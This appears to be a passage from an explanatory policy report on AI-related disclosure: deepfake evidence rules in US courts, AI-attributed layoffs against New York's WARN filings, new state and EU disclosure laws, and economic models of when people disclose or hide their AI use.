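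A high threshold creates the opposite danger, that the jury will hear fake evidence. Suppose instead that the manager offers a fake recording in which the tenant threatens him. The fake sounds perfect, and she cannot afford a forensic expert. If the judge won't consider whether the recording is fake without one, the manager only needs to testify that it is genuine, and the jury will hear it. The tenant can tell the jurors that she never said those words, but they may expect a guilty person to say the same.

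She might still manage without an expert. Work records could show that she was elsewhere when the conversation supposedly took place, the sort of indirect attack that 8% of the judges' comments described. She could also ask for the original file, and under Capra's list, she could use its absence against the manager. Judges can make this easier, at very little cost to a poor litigant, by asking about a doubtful recording's origin before deciding whether she has met the threshold. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute already advise judges to ask where such evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it.

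The draft also leaves a gap, because a challenger must produce evidence that generative AI fabricated the item, not merely that someone did. The low threshold would still apply to a fake made by splicing real recordings together, even if it were just as misleading. Capra justifies the limit by arguing that ordinary detection tools find older kinds of fakes more easily, and that a wider rule could catch legitimate uses of AI, such as sharpening security footage. But the tenant may know only that she never made the threat. A rule covering all fabricated recordings would spare her from guessing how the manager made this one.

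The draft also relies on judges to tell real recordings from fake ones. Capra argues that they will do this better than jurors because they see disputed evidence repeatedly. In the abstract of their article, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question whether anyone in the courtroom can do it well enough (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Experience may help a judge notice a suspicious file history, but it won't help much when a fake looks and sounds perfect.

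### How common is either problem?

Few federal judges have faced a dispute over a deepfake. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed them in early 2026 and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 of these judges had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Two-thirds of those had seen just one challenge in 2024 and 2025.

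These figures combine justified challenges with false alarms, so they cannot show which is more common. The Center traced four of the cases. In one, the court rejected an expert's report as late and never decided whether the material was fake. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip from a video the court had already admitted.

In a third, much more serious case, *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant gave federal prosecutors in Texas fabricated audiovisual material, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case against that person without explaining why, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. He also found nothing in the public record suggesting that a forensic examination caught the fake.

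The survey misses fakes that nobody questioned, and it does not cover state courts, which handle most family and housing disputes. The agenda book reproduces an NBC News interview with a California judge named Yew, who suspects that AI-made evidence is much more common than public reports suggest and knows of no central place where courts can record it. A Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa. These are impressions rather than counts, but they concern the courts where people are least likely to have an expert.

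False claims of fakery are just as hard to count. A lawyer who raises the possibility of a deepfake during negotiations may get a better settlement without filing an objection. When a judge rejects a challenge, this shows only that the challenger failed to prove it. A person can sincerely believe that a genuine recording is fake, especially if they do not remember the conversation.

### Why neither rule is in force

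In May 2026 the committee decided that a deepfake rule was not warranted for now, mainly because courts had seen so few cases. It planned to keep a draft ready in case that changed. Capra had set out a case for seeking public comment on a draft immediately. Even then, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and the committee could still have withdrawn it if the expected fakes never appeared.

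Judges are also split on whether to change the rules. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted a change, compared with five of the 15 who had, though 15 judges are too few to support much of a conclusion. The committee discussed the latest draft with technical experts in October but has not approved it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

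That project includes a separate proposal, Rule 707, for cases where the side presenting evidence admits that an AI produced it. For example, a police officer might present a match from facial recognition software without knowing how the software works. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that their methods were reliable, but it is unclear whether that requirement applies when no expert testifies. Rule 707 would apply it to the software's output.

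The committee published a version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, and one lawyer worried that hospitals' MRI scans would need an expert on the scanner. The Justice Department considered the existing rules adequate. A federal public defender, Nicole Owens, replied that police witnesses were already presenting results from systems they could not explain.

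The committee's redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert, and makes the party give notice before using the evidence. The committee would have to publish it for comment before adopting it, and in May it chose to consult experts before publishing it. No decision to publish the redraft has been made public.

Rule 707 could create its own incentive to hide AI involvement. An officer who picked out a suspect because AI software suggested him might testify only that he recognised the man from the video. The defence would then have no obvious reason to ask whether the software was reliable.

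## Why is AI blamed for layoffs in public but not on official forms?

A company that lays people off has to answer to investors, workers and regulators, whereas a police officer who hides AI's role in an identification has to satisfy only the court. The company may gain by attributing the layoffs to AI when addressing some of these groups and not mentioning AI to others. Two American records make it look as though many companies do this.

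Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

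The other record comes from New York, whose Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the notice has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that by February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and that none gave AI as a reason.

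That is the latest detailed count. Giella wrote on 3 December 2026 that no notice had cited AI, but described only the first year and gave no new total. The New York count may therefore miss the most relevant months. In November, employers nationwide attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

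### Why the gap does not prove lying

The two records cover different places and different events. New York employers announced only 5,334 of the 75,321 cuts that Challenger counted in November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Announcements can also cover plans for years ahead. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A New York employer, by contrast, files a notice about 90 days before a particular layoff.

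Many job cuts don't require a notice. Gutstein and Uddin explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) that a mass layoff normally counts only if it affects 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff. A company that dismisses 100 people from an office of 1,000 falls below both thresholds, as does one that stops replacing people who leave.

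Even if employers had filled out every notice truthfully, they might have cited AI only rarely. In 2025, employers cited it for less than 5% of announced cuts nationwide. The same share of the 28,300 workers covered by New York's notices would be about 1,300 people, and a few large employers could account for all of them.

Comparing a company's public statements with its official filings is more informative than comparing totals. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had discussed adopting AI, but none selected automation as a reason for layoffs in their New York filings, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). However, a company can use AI widely and still close a department for another reason.

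Employers may also read the form narrowly. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that New York added the box without amending the statute. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Even employment lawyers describe the duty differently. Gutstein and Uddin, for example, call the box mandatory.

The phrase "because of AI" is vague too. The table shows four things an employer might mean by it.

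| What the employer means | Example | Would it clearly belong in New York's box? |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does the work | Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs, citing AI | Yes, if AI took over the work |
| AI should be able to do the work later | Procter & Gamble plans cuts by 2030 | Not clearly, because the automation has yet to happen |
| Cutting staff will free money for AI | Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI" | Probably not |
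| AI has hurt the company's business | Software companies cut jobs after an AI-driven fall in their share prices | Probably not |

An employer could truthfully mention AI in a press release in any of the four cases. Expected automation is the hardest to classify. If a company dismisses its translators in May because it hopes to have working translation software by December, AI influenced the decision but has not replaced anyone yet. If the software fails, the company may hire translators again.

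### Amazon and UPS

Amazon gave several explanations for its job cuts within a few months. The NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* recounts that in June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years". That October, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. In a memo to staff, it described AI as a transformative technology and said it needed to be leaner. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed culture and too many layers of management.

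These statements may all be true, since Jassy's June forecast concerned later years. Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* discusses the cuts alongside the company's growing spending on AI, which suggests another possible link. Amazon left the New York box empty, which also matches what Jassy told investors. Amazon is therefore a poor example of a company that attributes layoffs to AI when speaking to shareholders but denies this to the state, though people often use it as one.

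In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies including AI had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. Machine learning, for example, let salespeople write proposals without asking pricing experts for help. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs. Fortune (2024) described this as an "AI two-step", in which companies show investors that AI lets them do more with less but avoid linking it directly to lost jobs.

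### The case that AI is a flattering excuse

In January 2026 the research firm Oxford Economics suggested that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). It argued that a company can appear modern and efficient by crediting AI instead of admitting to problems such as weak sales or past over-hiring. It also reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and generally it was not.

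Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune that when companies give details, they often say only that they expect AI to take over the work. He compared this with older "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price and never carried out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", meaning that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. His admission is more credible because he sells AI and benefits when people believe it can replace workers. He also said that some displacement was real, but had no figure for how many layoffs were of each kind.

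Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, also describes a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% of whom said that AI had not affected employment at their companies in the three years after ChatGPT's release. If they were right, most companies had no AI layoffs to report by early 2026. A minority of large companies could still have made many such layoffs, and the survey covered years when AI systems were much weaker.

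Blaming AI for layoffs does not reliably please investors. The *Financial Times* examined a year of AI-related job cuts in an analysis that *The Irish Times* republished in August 2026. Share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Many were software companies that investors already thought AI would harm, so mentioning AI may not have caused the poor performance. Executives might also keep using an excuse that often fails, particularly when they can point to the large share price rises at Block and Cisco.

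### The case that displacement is real

AI can reduce employment without causing layoffs, because employers can hire fewer people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers held steady or grew. Challenger's list of announced cuts and New York's notices would leave out most of this fall.

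In August 2025 the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, reported from a survey of businesses in and around New York City that AI use had risen notably but very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Some had cut back on hiring, and firms expected more layoffs in future. Firms had less to gain by misleading a survey than by impressing investors, so this supports the view that many of those that left the box empty were being honest at the time.

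Since then, the employers citing AI have become more varied. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI in November 2026, and were linking AI and automation to long-term plans for how people do the work. This makes it harder to explain the trend as struggling software companies trying to impress shareholders, though it does not show that the plans will succeed.

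Other late-2026 figures are hard to interpret. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's figures are not enough to identify a cause. Over the year to November, employers announced 41% fewer cuts than in 2025, but the number they attributed to AI more than doubled. Companies relabelling ordinary layoffs as AI-related could produce this pattern, but so could real displacement by AI, because much of the overall fall came from government employers, whose announced cuts fell by 92%.

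Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose 2.7% in 2025 and attributed some of the rise to AI, which weakens the argument from Oxford Economics. But the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found little difference in job growth, hiring or wages between occupations highly exposed to AI and other occupations.

Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI is helping companies manage with less hiring but does not find the large layoff announcements very credible. Her view fits the evidence from the first half of 2026 well. It may already understate layoffs caused by AI, because AI systems have improved quickly since then and companies are only now announcing how they plan to use them.

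### What an employer gains or risks

Investors may welcome news that software can do a department's work because they hope it will raise profits, but workers are likely to take it badly. A former Oracle strategist told the *Financial Times* that the company had pressed staff to use AI and that they were training their eventual replacement. Employees who expect this have a reason not to help, so a company that still needs them to adopt its AI may prefer to explain layoffs to them in terms of "layers" and "culture".

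An employer gains almost nothing by ticking the New York box. Workers get the same notice either way, but the first company to tick it would probably make the news, and the admission could help unions and legislators who want stricter rules. Two months before the box appeared, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' potential reluctance as an obstacle.

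Some companies do admit in formal documents for investors that AI has led to job cuts. Oracle, which cut about 21,000 jobs in a year, said in its annual report that AI deployments "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*.

### New disclosure laws

In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained in *SB 951* (2026), its analysis of a California bill, that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and how AI was contributing to layoffs. The table compares the main laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

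| Law or bill | Status | When it applies | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027 | AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement | AI-related information in the existing layoff notice |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | An employer files a WARN notice | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change |
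| New York AI Labor Information Act | The legislature passed it in June 2026, and no signature is publicly known | Every year, for publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Jobs and hours lost or added because of AI, and vacancies left unfilled |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Pending when lawyers reviewed it in May 2026 | AI or other automation causes large job losses "in whole or in substantial part" | The tasks to be automated and the supplier of the AI |
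| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Pending in both houses of Congress | Companies and federal agencies make AI-related layoffs | The layoffs, for a public report by the Department of Labor |

California's bill changed a good deal before it passed. A spring version included civil penalties that would have gone into a special fund, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The June version required a separate notice when 50 or more job losses were caused "in whole" by AI (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Employers could have avoided giving that notice by citing any other cause, such as weak sales.

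The final wording closes that loophole but still leaves out layoffs in which AI played a minor part. A company could have to tick New York's box because AI "contributed" to a layoff, but not have to report AI's role in an identical layoff in California. SB 951 leaves the coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

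California's governor signed a separate law on the same day, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on software to decide whom to dismiss. SB 951, by contrast, concerns software that takes over people's jobs. An employer could use AI for either purpose without the other, so "AI was involved in the layoff" is ambiguous here too.

The AI Labor Information Act would cover some of what layoff notices miss. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), this includes positions that businesses choose not to refill because of AI. But employers would have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, and two honest companies could reach very different estimates.

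The Automation Displacement Protection Act would go beyond collecting data by giving affected workers a 90-day transition with continued work, continued pay or retraining. An employer that broke the law could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, owe back pay, and face civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. These duties would give employers a stronger reason to deny that AI caused the cuts. Admitting AI use on the present form leads to little beyond bad publicity, but under the bill it could cost an employer three months' wages for every affected worker. The state would therefore need to be much better at detecting false denials.

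### False claims to investors

Federal securities law already punishes some false claims about AI. It forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Proving fraud under the best-known rule, Rule 10b-5, requires showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Under another provision, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act against a company that raises money with misleading statements, even if the company was merely careless.

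In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders required human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but did not fine it.

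In a more serious case that April, federal prosecutors brought criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and he raised more than $40 million. The charges are unproven, and each carries up to 20 years in prison.

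Neither case concerned layoffs, but similar reasoning could apply to them. Suppose a company tells investors that AI has replaced 4,000 support staff, when the company has moved their work to contractors abroad. Investors might pay more for its shares because they expect software to keep costs low permanently. The company's contracts and payroll could show that the claim was false.

Most statements about AI and layoffs are harder to challenge. "We expect AI to let us work with fewer people" is a forecast, and US law protects many forecasts from shareholders' lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. A company could also buy some AI software and truthfully say that AI had "helped". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast that a plan must name the work AI changes. Following this advice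 would make a company's claim much easier to check.

### Why the checkbox is weaker

Investors who overpay for shares because of a false claim about AI can sue for their losses, which a court can estimate. A worker whose employer wrongly leaves the automation box on New York's layoff form empty gets the same notice and pay as if the employer had ticked it. The harm is to the public, which gets worse information about the labour market, so no individual has much reason to sue.

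The penalties differ too. Under New York State Senate's *Section 860-H* (2014), an employer that fails to notify the state can owe up to $500 a day, but the section does not mention wrong answers about technology. A separate New York law makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. A prosecutor would have to prove that the employer knew automation had contributed to the layoffs, and the employer could say it took "contributed" to mean something stronger. New York State Senate bill S8928 would add disclosure of AI-related job losses to the WARN Act itself, which could at least settle whether employers have to answer.

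New York could easily check some answers by comparing layoff notices with what the same companies tell investors. If an employer wrote in its annual report that AI had reduced its workforce, it might then have to explain why it left the box empty. It may have a good reason, such as the automated jobs being in another state. Companies might respond by describing AI more vaguely to investors, though investors have lawyers and regulators who can press for details.

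## When do people obey a rule to disclose AI use?

An employer that ticks New York's automation box risks bad publicity and gets nothing in return. Similarly, people who admit to using AI in their own work often lose trust, credit or income as a result (the disclosure penalty). They have a selfish reason to obey a disclosure rule only if hiding their AI use would probably hurt them more.

### What an admission costs

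*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who either disclosed using AI or did not. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

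Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had checked it. It also fell whether they disclosed voluntarily or because a rule required it, so a designer cannot count on avoiding the penalty by explaining that her employer makes everyone disclose. Participants who liked technology also penalised disclosure, though less than others did.

In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. They also saw him as less committed and less authentic, and his way of working as less typical, and these judgments statistically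 accounted for the drop in trust. People expect some personal effort in a dismissal letter, so the gap might be smaller for a stock report.

Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of public health messages, likewise found that the source's trustworthiness suffered substantially when AI use came out afterwards. But people who hide their AI use may never be exposed, while those who disclose it are nearly certain to lose some trust. Suppose that admitting AI use would lower clients' trust in a designer by 20% and that exposure would lower it by 40%. On average, she would then lose less trust by hiding it unless the chance of exposure was above one in two.

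In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that fear of exposure can make people comply if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for example with AI detectors. This would work best where detectors are reliable, but they often miss AI text that someone has disguised. Schilke and Reimann also think the loss of trust may fade as AI use becomes normal, so disclosure would do people less harm even without enforcement.

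### Studies that found no penalty

Some later experiments found no harm from disclosure, but they often measured something other than trust in a person. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer. Most participants believed the labels. But a voter could find a message convincing and still think less of the campaign for using AI to write it.

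Studies of AI labels in advertising have had mixed results, according to the review of earlier work in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). One experiment found that four kinds of AI label did no harm to video advertisements. But the research company, MediaScience, ran the experiment together with its own AI video platform, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, and a company that sells AI video has an interest in finding no harm.

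The best evidence that disclosure has a benefit comes from *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, which summarises the study, readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text, and a disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Readers rated abstracts written by a human and edited by an AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust.

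These readers were already suspicious, which may explain why honesty helped. Most people seem less suspicious. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. Participants thought worse of the sender if they knew AI had written the email. When nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender almost exactly as they did when they knew a person had written it, although 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

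A reader might give the sender 6 points for an email written by a person and 3 for one written by AI, and think that AI writes a third of such emails. To be consistent, she should give the sender 5 points when the email doesn't say whether AI wrote it (two-thirds of 6 plus one-third of 3). Even participants who were reminded that AI might have written the email were more generous than the researchers thought justified. Someone who hides AI use therefore gets nearly as much credit as someone who did the work themselves.

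### Why silence ought to give people away

In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes this to a "worst-case" inference, in which rational buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has something to hide.

Suppose four illustrators each sell a book cover. If clients knew how each cover was made, they would pay $1,000 for the one drawn entirely by hand, $700 and $400 for the two made partly with AI, and $100 for the one that an AI generated. If all four illustrators stay silent, clients cannot tell the covers apart and pay the average, $550, for each.

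The illustrator who drew everything by hand can do better by proving it and charging $1,000. The average for the other three then falls to $400, so the one whose cover is worth $700 also proves how she made it. The average for the last two is then $250, so the third illustrator reveals the truth to get $400. The last one has nothing to gain by speaking, but clients can now infer from her silence that an AI made the cover. Economists call this unravelling.

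It depends on several assumptions:

- **Proof.** The illustrators can stay silent but cannot lie, because clients can verify whatever they say.
- **Cost.** Proving how they made a cover costs little compared with what they gain.
- **Knowledge.** Each illustrator knows how much AI went into the cover, and clients know that she knows.
- **Suspicion.** Clients notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

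The need for proof causes the most trouble. The process has to start with the illustrator who used no AI, and her claim is the hardest to verify. She can show drafts, but a rival could have an AI produce convincing ones. If clients cannot tell her true claim from a rival's false one, both will say "drawn by hand" and clients will go back to paying the average price. An admission of AI use is easier to believe, since few illustrators would invent one to earn less.

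Proof can also cost too much. If the first illustrator had to spend $600 to film herself at work and have someone check the film, she would keep only $400 of her $1,000, less than the $550 she would get by staying silent. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds what a party gains from disclosing. Full disclosure is therefore more plausible for an expensive painting than for a $30 greeting card.

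The other two assumptions are also doubtful. A lawyer may not know that a junior colleague used AI, and Zhu and Molnar's participants did not treat silence as a bad sign. The theory works imperfectly even for goods that are easier to check. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to use them, while makers of unhealthy food often leave them off. Mandatory labels changed what people bought by showing them the unfavorable nutrition facts.

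### A model of creators who can hide

If silence does not expose AI use, a rule needs some way to punish hiding it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI content. Each creator can work by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. A piece made by hand has a quality of 1 and earns revenue in proportion. The model uses these quantities:

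- r is the share of revenue that the platform keeps.
- c is the cost of working by hand, and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains with AI.
- v is the quality of AI work compared with human work.
- f is the fraction of its value that viewers still give AI work once they see a label. It ranges from 0 to 1 and differs between creators.
- β is the chance that the platform's detector catches hidden AI use.
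- k is the fraction of the remaining value that survives when viewers learn that the creator hid it.
- p is the penalty for being caught.

The creator's profit from each choice is:

By hand: (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δ × c

AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δ × c

Viewers value a creator's work less whenever the creator discloses AI use. A creator who hides it gets full value for the work if the detector misses the AI use, but if caught, faces the same lower valuation, a further loss of trust and the penalty.

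For example, suppose a video made by hand earns $1,000, of which the platform keeps 30%. The video costs $500 to make by hand and $300 to make equally well with AI. Labelled as AI, it keeps 75% of its value with a travel channel's viewers and 70% with a poetry channel's. The detector catches 60% of hidden AI use, and exposure cuts the remaining value by another 20%.

If the travel channel discloses, its video earns $750. The channel's 70% share is $525, which leaves $225 after costs. If the channel hides the AI use and there is no fine, the video has a 60% chance of earning $600 and a 40% chance of earning $1,000, or $760 on average. The channel's share then averages $532, which leaves $232 after costs. The table shows the average profit from each choice, with and without a fine of $50.

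| Choice | Travel channel, no fine | Travel channel, $50 fine | Poetry channel, no fine | Poetry channel, $50 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Use AI and disclose it | $225 | $225 | $190 | $190 |
| Use AI and hide it | $232 | $211 | $215 | $194 |

Both channels hide their AI use when there is no fine. A fine leads the travel channel to disclose and the poetry channel to stop using AI. A rule can therefore reduce hidden AI use without producing many disclosures, so a regulator who counted only labels would underestimate its effect.

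Such a small fine works only because the detector is fairly good and a creator who is caught loses viewers' trust even without a fine. Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is right more than half the time. If it caught only 20% of hidden AI use, the fine would have to exceed $850 to make the travel channel disclose. If it caught 4%, the fine would have to exceed $5,850, nearly six times what the video could earn. Karr and colleagues' detectors caught less than 4% of disguised abstracts.

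### When a platform wants disclosure

The platform gets a share of each video's revenue but pays none of the production costs. A creator who keeps 70% of the revenue and saves $200 by using AI would accept up to $286 less in total revenue, because the creator's share of that loss is $200. The platform would lose the other $86 and save nothing. A disclosure rule makes AI use less attractive, so it can keep some creators whose viewers dislike AI from switching to it.

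Suppose there are many channels like these two, with values of f spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a disclosure rule, the detector still labels the AI videos it catches, but their creators face no fine or extra loss of trust. The platform earns an average of $280 per video. With a rule and a $50 fine, the platform averages $288.

The rule isn't worthwhile for the platform when AI is too poor or too good. With these numbers, nobody uses AI if its work is worth less than about 71% of human work, so the rule changes nothing. Above about 129%, the platform wants creators to use AI, and labels only put viewers off, which reduces what the videos earn.

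Whether the platform gains from requiring disclosure also depends, for similar reasons, on how much money AI saves. If an AI video is 20% better than a human one, the platform gains only when AI costs between about 9% and 72% as much as working by hand. Above that range, creators switch to AI only where it earns them about as much as human work or more, so the platform has little to correct and the labels reduce its revenue. Below it, most creators use AI whatever the rule, and viewers value all the labelled work less.

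Wu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is best for the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. Their formulas support the condition on quality more strongly than the one on cost. In this example, if the quality of AI work equals that of human work, the platform gains from disclosure regardless of how much AI saves.

In the model, platforms may also enforce a legal duty half-heartedly. If a platform must have a disclosure rule, the most profitable fine for it to set falls to zero once AI is good enough. Better detection would then reduce its profit, because it would put labels on videos that earn more without them.

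### Who gains, and who is left out

"Optimal" here means most profitable for the platform. Disclosure lowers creators' total profit in every version of the model. In the example, their profit drops from an average of $248 per video to $229, a loss more than twice the platform's gain. Viewers count only through the revenue they bring in, so the model leaves out harms such as savings lost to a fake investment video, apart from any effect on engagement.

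It also assumes that false accusations do no harm. The detector wrongly flags human work as often as it misses AI, but a creator can appeal for free and always wins. Without appeals, a poetry channel that worked by hand would have a 40% chance of being fined and treated as a liar by viewers. Its average profit would fall from $200 to $63, and its best choice would become using AI and hiding it, at $194.

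*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabelled their human-made work as AI.

The model also treats AI use as all or nothing, so it leaves out people who admit to some AI use and hide the rest. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which tested a system for crediting AI use in social media posts, warns that someone could disclose using AI to remove a small object from an image when AI had generated the whole image. The partial admission might make the person look more honest. One participant in the study credited AI with "audio cleanup" on three posts that contained only images, which looks more like carelessness than deceit.

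Researchers, too, tend to disclose the AI uses least likely to be penalized. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI proposed hypotheses, helped develop theories or generated data. But the disclosures in conference papers mostly mentioned polishing text and editing code. Some authors may have used AI for nothing else, though people avoiding a penalty would likely disclose the same uses.

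Many people don't disclose their AI use even when a rule requires it, as He and Bu found in journals. Disclosure was rising by early 2025, and they suggest that journals' policies may be leading some researchers to declare their AI use. But *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu's analysis does not show that the policies caused the increase.

ICLR, an AI conference, will require a disclosure section in its 2027 papers, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). An author who used AI will then have to disclose it or make a false statement, instead of leaving it out. A false statement is easier to punish than an omission, though the conference still has to discover that the statement is false.

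### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose between the providers of AI systems and the deployers that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that it has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their systems' output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

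California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026 and added duties, starting later, for online platforms and the makers of recording devices.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | EU: providers of interactive systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | EU: providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
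| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | EU: deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Put hidden marks in AI output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool | California: providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| Show users a file's provenance record and avoid stripping it out | California: large online platforms | 1 January 2027 |
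| Offer to record a file's origin when someone captures it | California: makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028 |

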